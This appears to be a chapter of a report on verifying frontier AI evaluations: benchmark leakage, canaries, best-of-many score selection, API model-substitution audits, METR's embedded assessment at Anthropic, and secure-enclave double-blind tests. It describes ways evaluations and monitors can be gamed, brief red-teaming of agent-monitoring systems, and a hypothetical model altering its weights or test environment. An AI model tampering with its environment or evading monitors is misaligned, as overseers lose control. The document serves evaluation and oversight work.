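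Some recent models reproduce public tests almost in full. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four "base" models, which have had their main training but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 35% of the main version of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA.

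To see how much the scores depended on these items, the researchers marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. It can also be too lenient, because it misses items whose answers a model learned without the exact wording.

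Models trained to act as agents show signs of the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared two models from Moonshot on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks with grading rules that the model isn't shown. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. In a music task, when asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave the permitted range of all four voices, which appeared only in the hidden tests. One such case proves little, because a trained musician might guess conventional vocal ranges. The counts also come from an automatic judge, but the rise from 1 task to 9 is still hard to dismiss.

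An earlier study, *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), checked whether 31 models could predict the text of mathematics tests unusually well. Trask and colleagues read its results as strong evidence of leakage in about half the models. All this evidence concerns tests that developers could find on the internet. It shows that test items often get into training data, but not that developers take them from an evaluator's private API traffic.

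### Canary strings and planted answers

Canary strings like SecureBio's work best if they are long and random and appear in every test file. A cooperative developer can search its training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. The evaluator can also give a finished model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. If the missing half has 16 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, a model that wasn't trained on it has about 1 chance in 18 billion billion of producing it by chance.

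A canary can easily fail to show that a model was trained on the test questions. Someone may copy the questions without the string, or the string may appear too rarely in the training data for the model to memorize it. A canary can also cause a false alarm if people quote it in public when they discuss the test. In tests through an API, the developer receives only the questions, not the canary in the evaluator's file. If the evaluator adds the string to each question, the developer's software can use it to detect that a test is under way.

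The evaluator can plant wrong answers in the answer key, a method that doesn't depend on an odd-looking string. It writes ten extra multiple-choice questions with four options each, marks a wrong option as correct for each one, and leaves these questions out of the real score. A model that has learned the key will tend to repeat the planted mistakes, which a model that hasn't seen the key has no special reason to choose.

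Suppose a model that hasn't seen the key picks the planted option a quarter of the time, independently on each question. The probability that it matches the key on eight or more of the ten is

P = [45 × 3² + 10 × 3 + 1] / 4¹⁰ = 436 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0004.

The three terms count the ways to match exactly eight, nine and ten answers. A match this good would happen by luck about once in 2,400 tests, so the evaluator would have strong reason to suspect that the key had leaked.

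The calculation assumes that a model has a one-in-four chance of choosing the planted option. A capable model will usually choose the right answer, which makes a false alarm even less likely. But if the planted option is a tempting mistake that models make half the time, the probability of eight or more matches rises to about 5%. The evaluator should therefore choose the planted option at random from the wrong ones, and first try the questions on models that can't have seen the key. It should also account for the number of models it tests. If each model has a 0.0004 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among 100 models is about 4%.

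Planting wrong answers in the answer key reveals only a leak of the key. In an ordinary API test, the developer never receives the key. If it trains on the questions with answers from its own experts, the model will learn the correct answers rather than the planted ones. The method suits arrangements like FrontierMath, where the developer has the solutions. Even there, a developer that checks the key will notice ten wrong answers and may remove them.

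### Llama 4 and the choice of version

The developer also decides which model answers the questions. In April 2025 Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, but the model it had entered on Chatbot Arena under that name was an experimental version tuned for conversation. People who downloaded the weights therefore got a different model from the one voters had judged. Singh and colleagues note that the Arena did not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard matched the publicly available one.

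Meta had also tried out many versions in private. In a sample of Arena contests collected between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 unnamed Meta models on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 unnamed models on the main leaderboard, and university laboratories had none. The Arena let these companies see the scores and publish only the best one. More than half of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

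Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if every version is equally good. Each score is the true quality plus a random error that depends on which people voted and what they asked. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their typical size, the probability that all 27 scores are less than tσ above the true quality is Φ(t)²⁷, where Φ(t) is the probability for a single score. This equals one half when Φ(t) is about 0.975, which gives t ≈ 1.95. The best of the 27 scores therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.95σ too high, and on average it is 2.0σ too high.

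An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives a rough value for σ. They entered the same model twice under different names, without telling the Arena. It scored 1,052 the first time and 1,069 the second, with four other models ranked in between. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 11 points.

| Equally good versions tried | Average excess of the best score | In Arena points |
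|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |

Meta's versions presumably weren't equally good, so some of its gain may have been real. If the versions' true quality varies as much as the measurement error does, the best of 27 scores will be about 2.8σ above the average quality, but only half of that is luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart. Their simulations suggest bigger gains, but the figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another.

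In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer may prefer a low score. A model with an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly has an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer has 27 equally capable versions tested and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 40%. If the agreed danger threshold is 45%, the model will usually seem safe.

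Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score, stop companies from withdrawing scores, and limit how many versions each company can test in private, perhaps to three at a time. An evaluator can apply the same rules by asking the developer to publish a hash of the chosen checkpoint before receiving the first question, and afterwards to report every version it tested.

### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

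*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers how an auditor can check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. The company may instead answer with a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant. The auditor sees only the returned text, sometimes with word probabilities, and wants to catch substitutions without accusing honest companies.

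The simplest check compares two interfaces, such as the one the developer gave the evaluator before release and the one customers use afterwards. The auditor sends the same question to both many times and counts the answers. If one model picks option A 60% of the time and the other 20%, about 20 answers from each interface are enough to detect the difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the figures are 60% and 50%, the auditor needs nearly 400 answers from each. Telling similar models apart takes far more questions, or questions chosen because the two models answer them differently.

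An honest company can also change how a model answers without changing the model. It may raise the temperature, discourage repeated words or add standing instructions that users don't see. A test that is too sensitive will flag these changes as fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, is meant to distinguish such changes from fraud when a company sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

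The auditor sends 200 different questions and needs one answer to each. It then runs the advertised model on its own machine and measures how surprising that model finds every token of the answers. For each answer it computes

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σv,

where s is the surprise of the token that appeared, H is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and v is the variance of the surprise. An answer written by the advertised model should have a z near 0. The auditor next picks the temperature that brings the total of the 200 z values closest to 0, which removes any shift that affects all the answers. Finally, it counts the answers that still have a z above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more of them than honest versions of the model normally produce under 16 to 19 different settings. A test costs less than 16 cents in API fees, plus a few minutes on one chip.

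TokenRhythm tried the method on 26 interfaces that it judged honest, run by many companies. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. To measure detection, it mixed answers from other models into answers from the advertised one. The table shows how often the test detected the substitution with 200 questions, with Qwen3.8-27B as the advertised model and each provider's normal settings.

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
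|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row is the most relevant to an evaluator because it covers a developer serving its own earlier model from its own platform. Doubling the number of questions to 400 didn't help when 10% of the answers were replaced. The method did better with short answers and a fixed temperature, catching the same 10% substitution 42% of the time with 200 questions. An evaluator should therefore insist on controlling the settings.

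Two older tests caught none of the 10% substitutions in the short-answer trials, but TokenRhythm, which was promoting a rival method, had first adjusted them to tolerate the same honest settings. The trials also replaced at most a quarter of the answers, whereas a developer trying to mislead an evaluator could replace all of them. Full substitution might be easier to detect, but *API-TAIL* is designed to cancel out shifts common to all the answers, so its success with partial substitution may not extend to full substitution.

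An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it falls well short of proof. Suppose one company in 100 cheats, the test catches every cheat, and honest companies set off a false alarm 6.9% of the time, the worst rate TokenRhythm observed. There would then be about seven false accusations for every true one. TokenRhythm reported four worst-case rates for different models and settings. At the lowest, 0.2%, there would be about one false accusation for every five true ones.

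Passing the test doesn't show that the files are identical either, since *API-TAIL* accepts some compressed versions of a model as honest. Its questions came from everyday conversations, programming and mathematics. Such questions would probably reveal nothing if a developer fine-tuned a model to do badly on virology and left the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged. The evaluator would have to include virology questions in the comparison, and each one it sent would give the developer another question.

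*API-TAIL* also requires the weights of the advertised model, which an evaluator testing a closed model doesn't have. The evaluator can still compare the test interface with the public one, but the developer runs both. If the developer uses the same substitute model behind both, the answers will match and the comparison won't detect the substitution. To rule that out, the evaluator would need evidence about the computation, such as a cryptographic proof of which model ran.

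## Placing evaluators inside the company

Researchers call an evaluator who works in the developer's offices an embedded evaluator. An evaluator who tests a model through an API can't see what is running behind it, but an embedded evaluator can read the records of which checkpoint is running, ask the engineers about them, and notice if the answers don't match the records. The weights and documents stay with the developer.

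Developers took up the idea quickly in autumn 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment in full, then attacks it.

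### What employee-like access covers

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) explained in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but can require METR to redact some sensitive material.

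Anthropic explained the arrangement by saying that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators can read this information without it being made public, then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be experts in testing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

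METR's access grew in stages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on documents, including redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. In March 2026, according to METR's list of its work, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

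The formal terms of an evaluation are a poor guide to how much a developer will redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms, agreed before the October announcement, that let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing. Two weeks later METR published a second piece of work under terms that let Anthropic redact only non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the important evidence. The likely explanation is that there is more to redact when an evaluator sees more. The review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the second project used raw company data.

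### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

That second project was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change came from using AI in research. The project raised the same custody problem as a dangerous-capability evaluation, because nearly all the evidence belonged to the company being examined.

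Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees on the work inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's time. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR also received benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when models became available to most employees, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The dates matter because a model can speed up research inside the company long before its release, or without ever being released. METR neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records to show which model produced each score. Anthropic could decline individual requests,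 although METR got more access than it had expected.

METR concluded that Anthropic's rate of progress on well-specified tasks was probably about double its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

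METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models at twice the old rate, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

### What Anthropic redacted and what a reader can check

According to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers of the published report can see that something is missing, and roughly where.

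METR used that right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe in public: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

The redactions weakened the explanation for the rate more than the estimate of it. A reader can follow the benchmark analysis and see that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative assumptions. METR's judgement, which also used the redacted evidence, ranges from about 1.3 to 3. The two ranges are different kinds of estimate, but the redacted evidence doesn't seem to have narrowed the answer much.

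The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is much harder to check. Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks, which would help separate the effect of AI from that of hiring or a run of good ideas. The remaining evidence is weak and mixed. Brinsa reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and how fast staff work is quite different from how fast the models improve.

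Anthropic accepts METR's conclusions, but this is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because fast progress could well appeal to investors, even if it may alarm regulators. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing for what could be the biggest stock market flotation ever.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to provide the unredacted report but accepting that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) answered the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that Anthropic could show material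 to a committee in confidence even if it had a reason not to publish it.

Byrne has a good point, since Anthropic's stated worry is about other AI developers, and a parliamentary committee isn't one. A committee could leak the report, but Anthropic has already accepted that risk with METR's staff, so the remaining question is whether the committee could guard it as well as they do.

### The August risk report

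METR's work on a second document shows more clearly what outside evaluators gain from internal access. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and keeps fuller private versions. METR received the private version of the August 2026 report, along with other internal data.

In the public version, as Brinsa quotes it, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was true of the central estimate, but most readers would have taken "not yet" to mean something well short of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two"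 would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR found a difference in wording between two versions of a document by comparing them, which no test of the models through an API would have revealed. The comparison required access to both versions, but no special hardware or expertise.

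METR follows a similar practice in its own work. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for planned changes to the report. An appendix in each set out the differences.

### The case for embedding

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, makes the general case for placing evaluators inside the company. Third-party evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, but much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally. The paper recommends starting with three subjects: how a company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the aims their developers intended. Charnock and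 colleagues also want continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent problems.

An exercise at OpenAI illustrates why a single visit may not be enough. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An evaluator who had stayed could have checked the fixes by trying the same attacks again.

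Charnock and colleagues also argue that embedding allows access under stronger security controls. METR's experience supports this. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. METR does take confidentiality seriously. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of sensitivity and the use of codenames for unreleased models. Even so, a developer might reasonably prefer that an organisation of METR's size read confidential material on the developer's computers and take no copies away.

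For dangerous-capability evaluations, embedding evaluators has the same weakness as using a no-export environment. If SecureBio, one of Anthropic's evaluators, ran a private virology test in the company's offices, the questions would end up on Anthropic's machines. Giving evaluators an office and a staff pass can't prevent this, though sealed hardware might.

### The conditions evaluators want

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, SecureBio and GovAI who signed in a personal capacity. The table compares the letter's five conditions with METR's assessment of research speed, using details from Bot Mutiny, Brinsa, and Chan and Huamani.

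| Condition in the letter | What happened in METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, and accept no reward that depends on their findings | METR took no payment but used free Anthropic tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work |
| Companies embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree | METR did the work alone, but reported that its team was not unanimous |
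| Evaluators publish their methods, terms, findings and evidence, with redactions only for critical interests | METR disclosed the terms and the redactions, but Anthropic alone decided what to redact |
| Companies cannot retaliate, and evaluators have secure funding | Donors fund METR, which noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access |
| Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees | Anthropic could decline requests, and dropped a planned check partway through |

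The check that Anthropic dropped would have examined how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not reached a conclusion on it. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping it, but a company that can withdraw a question halfway through an evaluation has considerable influence over the final report.

The letter might not have prevented the redactions. It allows them for intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, and Anthropic could say that its research methods are intellectual property. The letter also requires the redaction process to be "time-limited", which could mean that the company must finish redacting by a deadline or that the redactions must eventually expire. Expiry would help readers more, because research secrets lose much of their commercial value as rivals catch up, while outsiders could still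 use the evidence to judge whether METR had read the situation correctly.

### Objections to embedding

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the central objection in its title. An evaluator's access shows readers that somebody looked, but not what that person saw or whether the conclusions follow from it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. METR's assessment does badly on repeatability, because a second evaluator would need Anthropic to open the same records again, and the index scores and interviews would have changed in the meantime.

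*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers the best available reply. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, accepts that a bare verdict from an evaluator is worth little, and argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but they could form their own view on the difficult questions of judgement. Publishing evidence also makes it easier to tell a competent evaluator from one that a company chose for being friendly.

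METR's assessment fell well short of that standard, as METR acknowledged when it wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Part of the trouble is that Cotra hopes companies will learn safety methods from one another's published evidence, in enough detail to copy them, while Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because other companies might learn from it how to go faster. A developer could probably satisfy both aims when publishing evidence about monitoring or alignment, but the two aims conflict for evidence about the speed of research, which is closely tied to how the research is done.

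Gyges objects to the evaluator rather than the evidence, arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for financial auditors applied.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. METR has since criticised the wording of Anthropic's risk report and disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had removed, which a compliant evaluator would be unlikely to do. METR can also afford to hire, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR works inside Anthropic by invitation and lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers.

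### What an embedded evaluator can keep and prove

The developer keeps custody of the evidence. Evaluators working on the developer's equipment can take a copy away only if the developer allows it, and it may have good reasons to refuse. They still leave with what they remember, which can't be hashed or deleted, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements, much as it does when an employee leaves.

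An evaluator that keeps no copies will find it hard to prove later what it saw. If Anthropic and METR disagreed about a figure in a redacted spreadsheet, METR would have its notes, and Anthropic would have the spreadsheet or a later version of it. Anthropic would also hold the access logs, which might show which files METR had opened and when.

An evaluator could protect itself by hashing each file as it reads it and leaving the hashes with a third party. If a parliamentary committee later obtained the files, it could confirm that they were the ones the evaluator had seen. Before hashing a single figure such as 1.97, the evaluator would have to add a secret random value, as with a short answer key. A matching hash would show that the company had presented this file, but not that the numbers in it were true. For an interview, the nearest equivalent is a dated note signed by both people.

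An evaluator can show that something was withheld only if it knew the thing existed. METR could report that Anthropic had redacted evidence METR had read and had dropped a planned check, but it could not report on a document that nobody had mentioned. Employee-like access improves on sending requests from outside because evaluators can search the company's systems themselves and compare what different employees tell them. To hide a bad test result, a developer would have to remove it from those systems and rely on every employee who knew of it to keep quiet. The developer could still succeed, because evaluators who find nothing cannot tell whether a file was hidden or never existed.

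## Running the test in sealed hardware

A secure enclave could let an evaluator test a model without either side handing its files to the other. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The developer sends in the weights, the evaluator sends in the questions, and only the agreed results come out.

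Cloud companies already sell enclaves to customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud company. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes an arrangement in which one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. A customer who rents a machine from Microsoft, for instance, may rely on Intel to keep Microsoft from reading the data.

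### How an enclave shows what it is running

Trask and colleagues explain that the protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key and a matching public key from these numbers. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. Forging a signature would require the private key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for each public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

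When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key for that session and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory. Anyone who examines the memory from outside finds only scrambled data, and the chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. However, Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the operator can still see which parts of memory a program uses and when.

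Encrypted memory is useless if the software inside the enclave sends the data out, so users need to know which software is running. Engineers solve this with measurement. Before a layer of software starts, the layer below it computes its hash. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program, and the chip adds each hash to a running record:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(layer)),

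where H is the hash function, m_old is the record so far, and ‖ means joining two strings. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can change a layer, or swap two of them, without changing the final value.

The chip then signs a statement of the measurements, called the attestation. It includes a public key that the enclave created at start-up, and users encrypt their data with this key so that only that enclave can read it. Without this key, a dishonest operator could show users a genuine attestation from one machine and receive their data on another. Each user also supplies a random number that must appear in the attestation, which stops the operator from presenting an old one.

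A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does, so someone has to read the source code and show that it produces a file with that hash. But building the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, for example when the build tool inserts the date. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who repeats it gets the same file and hash. Users don't all have to make these checks themselves. According to Trask and colleagues, one honest outsider who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

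Each user checks the chip's certificate, the random number and the measurements, and sends data only if everything matches. Users still have to trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers, whose code is secret. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using enclaves to govern AI is that the hardware is hard to audit. This may worry a Chinese developer more than an American one, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies.

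An attestation describes the enclave as it was at launch, so it can't detect later changes by itself. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its weights or its test environment during a cybersecurity test, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. This would require extra software that kept checking for changes and stopped the test when it found one.

### Protecting two users from each other

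An evaluation has two users who want to hide their files from each other as well as from the cloud company. Trask and colleagues explain how this can work using a classic puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave containing a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire reads the program and checks the attestation before sending a number.

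In an evaluation, the weights and the questions take the place of the bank balances. Two pilots have used PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, to manage the process. Each side uploads its files and code, and the code runs only after both have approved it. They also agree in advance who will receive the results. The side that starts the enclave can switch it off but gets no other special power. A developer hosting the enclave could therefore stop a test, but if the results went only to the evaluator, the developer couldn't wait to see a bad score before stopping it.

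The millionaires can read the whole program, but a developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets, and so may an evaluator's scoring code. Trask and colleagues propose checking the hidden parts against an allow-list. Secret code consists largely of elementary operations from public libraries, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. The software checks that the hidden code uses only operations on the agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then knows, without learning how the model works, that the hidden code can't export the test questions.

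The results could still carry secrets out. If the evaluator's hidden code could read the weights, it could disguise some of them as digits in the scores. The amount it could steal in each test depends on the size of the output. Ten scores of 4 bytes each make 40 bytes, so copying a terabyte of weights would take 25 billion tests. Five thousand written answers of 2,000 bytes each make 10 megabytes, so copying the weights that way would take 100,000 tests. Neither is practical, but a short description of the model's structure would easily fit into one set of answers. The developer should therefore let scoring code read only the model's answers.

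An attestation of the software doesn't show which weights the developer uploaded, because they arrive later as data. The agreed program could hash the weights and report the hash, but the evaluator would still have to find out whether customers later got the same file. Kendrea Beers and Helen Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, list protection against switching models among features that future systems could include.

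### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined tested the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as the first practical test they knew of in which two organisations used the enclave on NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip, to evaluate a model. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which neither side owned.

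Both organisations first made mock versions of their files, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used these to write the evaluation code, which both sides reviewed and signed. PySyft moved the real files into the enclave over an encrypted channel, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut the enclave down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest creating and approving the computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* gives a less precise figure of under two hours for the evaluation.

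Since approval took most of the time, a longer test might not take much longer to arrange. But the 28 minutes don't include setting up the servers, and the test used only five public questions, which gave the reviewers little to worry about. Reviewers would presumably take far longer to check code that handles a secret model and weapons questions. Some participants already found the technical detail heavy and asked for something like the padlock that a web browser shows beside a secure address.

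The trial also let Anthropic read the institute's evaluation code and let the researcher see the model's full structure. This did no harm with GPT-2, but a developer would want to hide the structure of an unreleased model.

### The 2026 pilot with Gemini

In August 2026 Google announced a pilot with its own Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small 2025 model whose weights it has not published. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the partners as OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 trial had not reached the main goal of having two organisations protect files that were actually confidential.

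AVERI tested the model first, using prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark. A reserve set contains test items that nobody has yet shown to any model. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute then used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

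The enclave ran on a machine in Google's cloud with a single H100 and an Intel processor that used TDX, Intel's enclave technology for whole virtual machines. Google streamed the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them and decrypted the answers, which its own staff graded. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and AVERI never saw the weights.

The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no scores, so it is evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety. The method makes grading harder to dispute. If Google thought AVERI had marked a harmless answer as dangerous, it would have to ask AVERI to reveal the prompt and answer, or find someone both sides trusted to look at them.

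Trask and colleagues disclose several gaps, including that some of Google's code for running Gemini used proprietary operations that the partners could neither inspect nor put on an allow-list. Google told AVERI about the problem, and AVERI then accepted the arrangement.

The operating system had a different weakness. Outsiders can't reproduce a particular build, because Google's private signing keys are among the inputs. They have validated the build process, though, and Google publishes the source code and expected hashes. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google more.

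### Google as model owner and cloud operator

The two pilots divided the roles very differently:

| Role | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Anthropic, with GPT-2 as a stand-in | Google |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, then Singapore's institute |
| Cloud operator | Microsoft | Google |
| Processor maker | AMD | Intel |
| AI chip maker | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Attestation services | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |

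Trask and colleagues argue that users can trust an enclave if they think the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude against them. In the 2024 trial, Anthropic ran neither the cloud nor the attestation services, so it would have needed another company's help to read the institute's questions. In the 2026 pilot, the company with the most reason to want the questions also ran the machine.

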